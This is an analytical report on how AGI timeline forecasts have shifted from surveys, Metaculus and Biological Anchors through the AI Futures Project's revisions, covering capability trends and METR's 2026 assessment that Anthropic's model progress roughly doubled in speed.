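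Sarma and colleagues regard the shift towards earlier dates as stronger evidence because surveys, prediction sites and models based on computing power all show it. But these methods are less independent than they seem, because survey respondents, prediction site users and model builders all saw ChatGPT at the same time, and many of them read one another's work.

### Long-range panels and Metaculus

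The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel gives later dates than AI Impacts' latest respondents. In spring 2026, its median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050 and its median superforecaster in 2047. The definition requires the AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so falling short in just one would delay the date.

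Both dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Someone who held both median views would put the probability of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, so they would not reach 50% until after 2050. Headlines that compare 2050 with AI Impacts' 2042 therefore understate the disagreement, although the definitions also differ.

Metaculus users expect AGI much sooner. According to Sarma and colleagues, by 2025 the Metaculus estimates had fallen from about 50 years away to about five, which implied AGI around 2030. The forecast dates then began to move later. In late July 2026, the median for the first general AI system was October 2032, a little over six years away, and the median for a weaker version was August 2028.

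Some of this drift is expected as time passes. But the median moved later by more than the time that had passed, so users must also have changed their minds about the pace of progress or about what the question requires. A later Metaculus date doesn't show that users think software is improving more slowly, because the general AI question includes tests of robotics. Users may delay their dates because of slow progress with robot hands, even if they have become more impressed by language models.

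### Biological Anchors

A model has one advantage over a survey as evidence, because its author has to write down the assumptions behind it, and some of them can be checked long before the forecast can. Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* (2020), the most influential model of the early 2020s, forecast that AGI would arrive in the 2050s.

Cotra treated AGI as a matter of having enough computation. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains the method. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10^23 arithmetic operations to train. Cotra took five guesses about how many operations would be needed for AGI, such as one based on the computing capacity of the human brain, and combined them into a weighted average. She then estimated how fast the available computation was growing. The wait is

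years = ln(required / available) / ln(growth per year).

Effective compute grows each year by the product of three factors: how much more companies spend, how much cheaper computation becomes, and how much algorithmic improvements reduce the computation required for the same result.

In 2025 John Crox compared Cotra's assumptions with Epoch AI's data for the years since 2020. Cotra had come close on spending and the price of computation, but had left out the growing length of training runs. Her main error was assuming that algorithmic efficiency would improve by about 30% a year. Epoch AI's figure was 200%, which is a tripling each year. In all, effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 each year.

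The assumed rate of algorithmic progress affects the forecast more when physical computation grows slowly. Suppose that AGI needs 10^35 operations, a figure chosen only for illustration, and that physical computation grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, as Epoch AI found. The wait from 2020 is then about 18 years with Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress and 12 with the measured rate. If physical computation grew by a factor of only 1.4 a year, the waits would be 46 and 19 years.

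Cotra had warned readers about this input, writing that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends." Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program called AlexNet had halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She then slowed the rate, because researchers can improve a narrow task with a clear score more easily than the broad abilities that AGI would need. Her argument was reasonable, but the adjustment made the forecast worse. On a logarithmic scale, about 30% of the gap between her rate and the measured one comes from her adjustment and the rest from the study.

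Later research explained why the study misled her. AlexNet's task was easy by then, and measured algorithmic progress is about ten times slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the efficiency gains, than on hard ones, where many remain.

Astral Codex Ten calls the date in the 2050s implausible, but AGI has not arrived, so this verdict rests on newer forecasts that may also be wrong. The verdict on the model's inputs is much firmer. By 2022, Cotra had shortened her own estimate to 2040. Tom Davidson's extended version of the model, which let AI speed up its own development, gave 2043. But AI had barely begun to speed up research when forecasters abandoned the 2050s, so leaving this effect out of the original model can explain little of its error.

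### *AI 2027* and its milestones

The AI Futures Project's work relies much more on expectations about self-improvement. Its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), describes a company that automates its own research and reaches superhuman AI by the end of 2027. Many readers took this as a prediction of that date. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later.

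A forecaster's most likely year for AGI can be earlier than her median because the possible dates extend much further after that year than before it. Suppose someone gives AGI a 3% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 50% later or never. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is the end of 2029. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's authors, described the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed. Daniel Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing the scenario.

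The project has since forecast several different milestones, and press accounts often mix them up:

- An automated coder exists when the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A superhuman AI researcher exists when the company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without any AI.
- Top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

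The table shows the medians of Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the project's forecasters.

| When they held it | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (K.); superhuman coder (L.) | 2028 | 2030 |
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Before November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
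| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Lifland's 2030 forecast was for a superhuman coder, while his 2032 forecast was for an automated coder, a somewhat weaker milestone. The two-year shift therefore understates how much more cautious he became in 2025.

### Slower than the scenario

The later dates forecast that winter came largely from a new model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that this model predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*, in significant part because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before it could fully automate coding.

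In February 2026 the forecasters also graded their scenario, estimating that progress during 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Observer reported that they now expected AGI between 2029 and 2032. At 65% of the predicted pace throughout, 24 months of progress would take 37, so an event due in spring 2027 would happen in spring 2028. The winter medians were later than this because they were also based on the new model.

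The grade averages very different measures. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that "uplift", the speedup that AI gives to research, was at 17% of its predicted level, while revenue was at 80%. The overall figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and the building of data centres. If the grade had been based on AI's effect on actual work, the scenario would have scored much lower.

The low grade for uplift may be too harsh, however. The AI Futures Project explained in a reply to readers that it had set the starting value too high because METR had not yet published its trial of experienced developers. By the end of 2025, uplift was about where the forecasters had thought it was at the start of that year. If the starting value was wrong, uplift rose a good deal during the year but still ended well below the forecast.

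### Partial reversal in spring

Within about three months, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR had revised its time horizons, and new models had continued the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 and decided that an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of one year instead of three.

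The doubling time had the larger effect. METR's longest 80% horizon in April was 1.5 hours. If a working year has 2,000 hours and the doubling time stays constant, the wait for an automated coder changes as follows:

- three years' work, doubling every 5.5 months: 66 months
- three years' work, doubling every 4 months: 48 months
- one year's work, doubling every 4 months: 42 months

The last line leads to autumn 2029, more than a year after Kokotajlo's actual median. He expects the doublings themselves to get faster.

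Another reason the forecasters gave was that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. They also noted that some AI company researchers they respect still expected automated research even sooner than they did, but gave such claims little weight.

A forecaster writing for the research group Redwood Research also lengthened his timelines in 2025 and shortened them in 2026. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his probability of full automation of AI research before 2028, because 2025 had not brought the unusually fast progress he had thought quite possible. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he shifted towards faster progress. He wrote that one of his mistakes had been expecting AI's time horizon on easy-to-check software tasks to be about four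 times as long as on METR's tasks, when it now seemed to be about 20 times as long.

The similarity between the two paths is a reason to be cautious about both. The forecasters follow each other's work and watch the same few models, so their revisions are far from independent.

### New methods in summer

By August the forecasters had lost some confidence in time horizons as a guide. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two other ways to estimate when one would arrive, based on revenue and on coding uplift, and gave uplift the most weight.

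The simplest version assumes that the speedup beyond normal pace, (uplift − 1), grows exponentially. With U for uplift and d for the doubling time,

months to automated coder = d × log₂((U at automation − 1) / (U today − 1)).

Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at automation. The table applies the formula to these values, then changes one at a time to another value the forecasters discussed.

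| Assumption | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.04, not 2 | 44 months | Spring 2030 |
| Doubling time is 3.6 months, not 5 | 15 months | Late 2027 |
| Uplift at automation is 32, not 20 | 25 months | September 2028 |

The starting value causes the largest change, and it comes mostly from people's own estimates of their productivity. The average estimate in surveys of Anthropic's staff had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, while Kokotajlo took 1.04 as a rough lower bound from METR's second trial of developers. If staff consistently exaggerate (uplift − 1) by a factor of two, the formula's date is too early by only one doubling time. If they exaggerate more as the tools become more popular, the estimated doubling time is also too short, and the error could be much larger.

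Kokotajlo was struck that estimates based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave almost the same date, and he became somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because he chose the parameters for all three. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

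The forecasters mostly adjusted their models' results to be more cautious. Brendan Halstead's version gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, which he cut to 60% because the model might have left something out. In 2025, Lifland had similarly chosen 2030 for a superhuman coder when the earlier model gave December 2028. By August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate, but he held that view for less than three months.

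The update also regraded the scenario and put the pace at 70% to 90%. Comparing this grade with February's doesn't show how much progress had sped up, because the forecasters had dropped old predictions about benchmarks and computing power from the calculation and split the estimate of uplift in two. They also found that some predictions had clearly missed, since China had not merged its AI projects and the public seemed no more concerned about AI in surveys.

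In August, the forecasters began basing their dates on the assumption that AI development would go as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, they had not been clear about whether they allowed for governments or companies slowing it down. This makes the dates harder to compare across updates, because the change could move a date earlier even if nobody had changed their mind about the technology.

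### The revision of November 2026

The sharpest revision came after METR reported in early November that Anthropic was advancing AI about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI itself. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI's help alone made progress 1.7 times as fast, which would put Anthropic five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been below 4% even in their model's most aggressive forecast.

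All of the forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only even odds of one by the end of 2028. They also put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. They supported the revision with several methods, which gave these dates for the superhuman AI researcher:

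| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Continue the growth in self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Continue the rise in Anthropic's share of automated tasks | Late 2027 |
| Continue the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| A simple feedback model by Tom Davidson | 2027 |
| The full model, restricted to futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

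Most of these methods rely on the METR report, figures from Anthropic or both, so an error in that evidence would affect several dates at once. The last line needs particular care because the forecasters kept only the simulated futures in which AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. This discards more than 96% of the simulations under any of their settings. The remaining ones started from assumptions of unusually rapid automation, so they also show more of it afterward. When the forecasters also required a speedup of 1.2 in May, the date moved later.

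Lifland and colleagues investigated why their model's forecast had been so far off but reached no firm conclusion. One possible source of the error is their decision the previous winter to push their forecasts later, partly because they expected less speedup before full automation. If METR is right, they should have raised their estimate of that speedup instead of lowering it.

### Overreaction or late correction

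An unexpected result should move a forecast, but the right amount depends on how often such a result would be reported if it were false. Suppose a forecaster gives a real speedup of this size a 4% chance, and thinks METR would report one 80% of the time if it existed. If METR would also report one 10% of the time when none existed, the report should raise her probability to 25%. If that false-alarm rate were only 2%, her probability should rise to 63%. The dispute over the November revision is partly about this rate, which outsiders can't easily judge. Mother Jones reported that Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence, and that OpenAI, on a similar measure, found only a small increase in its own rate of progress.

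The economist Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that people are revising too quickly, though he endorsed METR's findings at first. One of his objections is that even if AI soon surpasses people at AI research, it may need data from other fields before it can surpass experts in them, and METR studied only AI research. Someone who already expected progress to stall between those two milestones therefore has no new reason to change her mind. The objection doesn't affect the forecast for a superhuman AI researcher, but it matters a lot for the 35% to 65% for top-expert-dominating AI.

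Tadepalli also doubts that AI's help explains most of the speedup. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, doubling this computing power relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast even if AI helps no more than before. Tadepalli therefore expects extra computing power to contribute about as much to the speedup as AI's help.

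His most concrete argument uses people's choices instead of their estimates. He had earlier attributed a speedup of about 1.6 to AI by assuming that it made each researcher seven times as fast. He now calculates that a company in that position would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. His figures fit a rule in which a team's speed rises with the square root of its size, so making everyone seven times as fast is equivalent to having 49 times as many people. OpenAI gave its researchers a similar choice in *Research acceleration* (2026). Tadepalli reports that the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep frontier AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2, an older model. By the same rule, this is equivalent to making each researcher only 1/√0.6 ≈ 1.3 times as fast. He concludes that AI's help would then speed up overall progress by a factor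 of 1.10 to 1.12, and guesses that the true figure is somewhat higher.

This is a strong reason to distrust the largest self-reports, but the comparison isn't exact. OpenAI's researchers work at a different company, and they compared frontier AI with an older AI model that was already useful, not with having no AI. Their answers are also hypothetical, since a researcher who says she would give up 40% of her colleagues has not had to do it.

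Naam thinks the forecasts were too fast even before November. He reads OpenAI's internal data as showing that the length of research task AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. He attributes the gap to benchmarks made of tasks that a computer can mark, which are tidier than real work.

Other critics think the forecasters were late to revise their forecasts. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that anyone who made a major revision after the METR report had made a mistake before it. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid acceleration for months. Six weeks before the report, Anthropic's documentation for one of its models had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x. Mowshowitz implies that people should have expected what a report from inside the company would find.

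By the rule about predictable revisions, a forecaster who could have foreseen that METR would confirm the companies' claims should have moved her date when the companies made them. But it was reasonable to discount claims from companies that benefit from seeming to advance quickly, and to give more weight to an outside check. A forecaster who gave those claims a 30% chance of being right would have had to revise her date a great deal once METR confirmed them, without having made any mistake.

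Mowshowitz also worries that some people are overreacting and now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year somewhat below even, so he and the AI Futures Project disagree less about the probability than about when the evidence for it became available.

The target dates in the new forecasts are much closer than most in this field, but the forecasts may still be hard to score. They assume that nobody substantially slows AI development, while Lifland and colleagues urge companies to slow it. If companies do so and 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher, nobody will know whether the forecast was wrong.

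## Measurements of capability: plateaus, jumps and the 2026 acceleration

Forecasters revise their dates when they think AI progress has slowed or sped up. In November 2024, and again in August 2025, many commentators thought it had slowed. In November 2026, METR concluded that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. The two claims of a slowdown are now easy to test because long series of measurements cover the months before and after them. METR's claim is harder to test because Anthropic withheld most of the evidence.

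### The two long series

The table gives Epoch AI's ECI scores and METR's 50% time horizons. METR changed its task set in January 2026, so GPT-5's horizon is longer here than the 2 hours 17 minutes METR first reported. The horizons up to Claude Opus 4.5 predate a March 2026 correction that lowered recent values by up to 20%.

| Model | Date | ECI | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.5 minutes |
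| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only about 4 points higher than GPT-4, which was released fifteen months earlier. The frontier gained the next 12 points in six months and has gained about 14 points a year since o1. Time horizons doubled every four and a half months on average between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

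The growth rate of time horizons is better established than their length. METR treats the average human time for each task as exactly known, although it often comes from a few people or from an estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for this uncertainty, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

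The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short, and recent models would have longer horizons than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

### Larger training runs in late 2024

Until 2024, companies improved their models mainly by pre-training larger ones on more text. In November 2024, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next large model, codenamed Orion, was a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start his own company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on social media that "there is no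 wall."

The reports were largely right about Orion. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as GPT-4.5 and called it its largest model yet, but it did worse than OpenAI's small reasoning models on tests of mathematics and programming. Within two months, OpenAI announced that it would end developers' access to it. The frontier's small gain on the ECI in the fifteen months after GPT-4 also supports the impression that progress had been slow.

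Many readers mistook a problem with one method for a problem with AI as a whole. OpenAI had already released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. The full version, released in December, scored 12 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a gain that would have taken about a year and a half at the pace Epoch AI found before the spring of 2024. Sutskever's claim was narrower than the headlines, since he also told Reuters that everyone was looking for the next thing to scale.

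Neither series was available in November 2024. METR first published its time horizons in March 2025, and Epoch AI introduced the ECI that autumn. People had to judge from leaks and from scores on individual tests, many of which were close to saturation. A careful reader could still have noticed that o1-preview's results in mathematics were far ahead of any earlier OpenAI model's.

### ARC-AGI-1

The clearest jump came a month after those reports, on a set of puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1, which François Chollet published in 2019 while he was a researcher at Google. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising other puzzles helps little. People find most of the puzzles easy.

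On the ARC-AGI test, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored only 5% four years later. The preview of o1 reached 21% in September 2024. On December 20, OpenAI and ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, announced that o3 had scored 75.7%. With 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5%.

ARC Prize put the cost of the cheaper run at roughly $20 to $30 per puzzle, which implies thousands of dollars per puzzle for the more expensive one. Both figures are rough because OpenAI had not yet set a price for the model. The price then fell quickly, and in December 2025 ARC Prize reported a score of 90.5% for GPT-5.2 Pro at less than $12 per puzzle.

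The improvement looked sudden partly because a solver gets credit only if every square of the grid is right, which hides partial progress. After the same conversion used for the survey forecasts, ln(s / (1 − s)), the score rose by 1.6 units from GPT-4o to o1-preview and by 2.5 from o1-preview to o3. On this scale, about 40% of the total improvement came in the first step, when the raw score rose by only 16 percentage points and few people outside the field noticed.

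Specialised programs had also been improving. By November 2024 the best entries in ARC Prize's annual contest scored about 55% on a similar set of puzzles, under tight limits on computation. The jump across all systems was therefore much smaller than the jump from 21% to 76% among general-purpose models.

The jump was real, although OpenAI had included public practice puzzles in o3's training. A different version of o3, released in April 2025, scored no more than 53% at the settings ARC Prize could test fully. That was still ten times GPT-4o's score a year earlier, and no extrapolation from the results of 2020 to early 2024 would have predicted it. For forecasting, the new method mattered more than the years of low scores. ARC Prize has since introduced harder versions of the test, including ARC-AGI-3, on which scores began near zero again.

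### The disappointment with GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, after more than two years of anticipation. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the field, called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming." In The New Yorker, the computer scientist Cal Newport raised the possibility that AI might not get much better. Many users disliked GPT-5's colder tone and missed GPT-4o, which OpenAI soon restored for paying customers. Altman admitted that a fault in the feature that chooses a model for each question had made GPT-5 seem less capable on its first day.

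The critics were right that GPT-5 was a modest step beyond o3, which was less than four months older. By METR's original figures, the time horizon rose from about an hour and a half to 2 hours 17 minutes, a doubling time of a little over six months. That is close to the long-run trend and slower than the four-month doubling time METR had suspected since 2024.

GPT-5 scored 7.7 points higher on the ECI than o1, which came out eight months earlier. A trend of 15 points a year would have produced a gain of 10 points over that period. The shortfall of 2.3 points is too small to show a slowdown if each score has a random error of about 2 points.

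GPT-5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4 and had a time horizon about 60 times as long. On METR's long-run trend of one doubling every seven months, the time horizon would have grown from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to about an hour by August 2025, but GPT-5's was three and a half hours. OpenAI had released several reasoning models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so its customers had already seen most of the improvement before GPT-5 came out.

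GPT-5 was also poor evidence about larger training runs. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI had trained it with less computation than GPT-4.5. GPT-5 still scored higher than GPT-4.5 on Ho and colleagues' scale, by about as much as the frontier gains in a year.

Claude Opus 4.5 extended the time horizon by half within four months, and Claude Opus 4.6 more than doubled it by February 2026. The Redwood Research forecaster who had lengthened his timelines after GPT-5 then shortened them. METR dates the start of Anthropic's acceleration to October 2025, two months after GPT-5 came out.

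### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

It is easy to draw a bend in a chart after the fact. In April 2026 Epoch AI tried a stricter test, in which it judged eight kinds of curve by how well each one predicted results it had not yet seen. It used four measures of capability:

- the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, which turns steady doubling into a straight line
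- an index that combines several mathematics tests, including FrontierMath
- an index of results on WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning problems

The simplest curve was a single straight line. Another used two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. A third was a line that could bend, with whether and where it bent estimated from the data. The other five steepened continuously at different rates, and the most extreme reached infinity at a finite date.

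A curve with more adjustable parts will always fit old data at least as well as a simpler one of the same type, even if the extra parts fit only noise. Epoch AI therefore fitted each curve to the early results alone and measured its error on the later ones. It added one more result to the early group and repeated the exercise until it ran out of data. Before looking at the outcome, it chose to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months, using

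error = √((1/n) × Σ(actual − predicted)²).

To test whether the ranking depended on a single unusual model, Epoch AI dropped results one at a time, or a tenth at a time, and checked whether a different curve would have ranked first. It also prepared the data in four ways, including one that used only models that set a record and another that used the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The main conclusions held in all of these tests.

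Fitting two separate lines gave the best predictions on three of the measures, all of which had accelerated. WeirdML showed no acceleration, perhaps because companies had done little training for its restrictive conditions.

The study is good evidence that progress sped up in 2024, but weaker evidence about the exact cause. Within a few months, companies began to train models more heavily by reinforcement learning (which rewards successful answers), give them more computation for each answer, and let them reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's split between reasoning and other models can't separate the effects of these changes.

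There was also little data. Each curve needed four or five results before it could predict anything, so the comparison on the ECI began in June 2024 and covered less than two years. The best-performing curve, a straight line for reasoning models, describes steady progress after a single change of speed. If METR is right about Anthropic, the company was already progressing faster than that line when Epoch AI published it.

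### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29. They examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and headcount, and internal surveys, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

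The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, gaining about as much in the year to October 2026 as in the previous two years together. The Indian Express reported that this estimate depends partly on three models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October but not released. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that an earlier Anthropic document, which did not include the newest internal models, put the increase in speed at about 1.7 times.

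METR's report contains three ranges for the speedup, which are easy to confuse:

- 1.5 to 2.8 is the 95% confidence interval for the growth of AECI, given METR's preferred method.
- 1.1 to 2.9 is the spread of estimates that METR got from other choices of method.
- 1.3 to 3 is METR's broader judgement of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks, with about 2 as the best guess.

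The broader judgement also draws on evidence that Anthropic redacted. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that members of METR's team disagreed and remained uncertain, although the group as a whole believed the rate had doubled. Many of them had not expected such a large speedup, because each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last and much progress depends on training compute.

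METR is confident that Anthropic did not achieve the speedup by increasing its training compute faster than before. It guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the speedup in October 2026, but that other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. If the overall factor is 1.9, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI's help alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. The AI Futures Project used this figure when it revised its timelines.

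Little public evidence supports the 80% figure. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reported that METR had no decisive evidence of AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. In informal polls, users of the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR gave these answers little weight because the respondents had not thought about them for long. AI systems had not yet carried out any major part of model training on their own.

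### How much faster researchers would have to be

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why doubling overall progress requires much more than doubling researchers' speed. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

Suppose that better methods normally supply a share s of the growth in capability, and that training compute, which supplies the rest, keeps growing as before. For total growth to double, methods must improve m times as fast, where

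(1 − s) + s × m = 2, so m = 1 + 1/s.

The estimates of Ho and colleagues put s at about 55%, which makes m about 2.8. Researchers also need computation to test their ideas. In a simple model where their work and their experiments matter equally,

m = √(work × experiment compute),

with both measured relative to their usual trend. If experiment compute stays on trend, the amount of work has to rise by a factor of m², or about 8. Cotra gives a range of 4 to 9 at the start of an acceleration, and guesses about 10 by now, because faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner.

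Cotra finds it striking that this is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported. The agreement is weak support, because the developers in METR's first trial badly misjudged their own speed. Tadepalli's calculation from the choices of OpenAI's researchers gave a factor of only about 1.3. Differences between the two companies can't easily explain the gap between 1.3 and 10, so at least one of the assumptions is probably far wrong.

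### What Anthropic withheld

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. It acknowledges that readers therefore have to trust its judgement more than they should on a question this important. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a different group might have drawn different conclusions from it.

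Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and promised Anthropic's own analysis of its speed within weeks.

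Anthropic's previous public account, its August 2026 risk report, put the speedup at "less than a factor of 2." Rodriguez reports in *AI is now building AI twice as fast* that METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private figures. Readers of the public report could not tell whether the speedup was that large or closer to 1.2.

The distinction matters because Anthropic has promised stronger precautions once progress reaches twice its earlier rate and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already met this threshold, although it agrees with Anthropic that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to Rodriguez, a later filing stated that Anthropic had met it.

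### A steeper line or a single jump

AECI rose sharply with Claude Mythos, which came from a much larger training run than earlier Claude models. According to Rodriguez, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that such a run usually brings a one-off gain. Excluding that gain, Anthropic's progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. A jump with no change of slope does not. Neither analyst therefore removes the acceleration, but either would make it considerably smaller than METR's estimate.

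More scores would help to decide between them. On dprkay's chart, Anthropic's recent trend is about 29 points a year, so the earlier one was about 15. A speedup of 1.4 would give about 21. Over the next six months, METR's trend predicts a gain of 14.5 points and Ord's predicts 10.7. If each score has a random error of 2 points, this difference is little more than one standard deviation, too small to tell the two trends apart. After a year the difference would be 7.6 points, or 2.7 standard deviations, which is fairly convincing. dprkay's slope lies between the two and would be hard to distinguish from either even after a year.

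The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies to Ord that test scores were the main evidence METR could publish for its conclusion, but not its main reason for reaching it. METR has stated that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This is a fair defence of METR's judgement, but Ord cannot examine the redacted evidence.

A second objection is that the acceleration, though real, may not be new. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist looked at each company's record separately and found that OpenAI accounted for most of the acceleration that Epoch AI found in 2024. Anthropic's models kept improving at the same rate that year, then sped up in late 2025. Each company had sped up once, by a factor of about two. Few people attributed OpenAI's acceleration to AI agents, which were still poor at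 the time, so Anthropic may have got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did.

This explanation would also account for the drop in the speedup from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been unusually low, which would make its later progress look faster, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. If Anthropic was partly catching up, its pace could slow once it caught up.

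Nostalgebraist's account does not easily explain why Anthropic's trend changed eight months after the company released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. Anthropic may have needed that long to expand the new kind of training. His account implies that the trend will follow a straight line from now on, whereas the line would keep getting steeper if AI were speeding up research. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months, but because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders cannot judge how strong these signs are.

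### More spending on research

A company can also make faster progress by spending more. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam reports a finding by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis does not determine how much of the gain came from AI.

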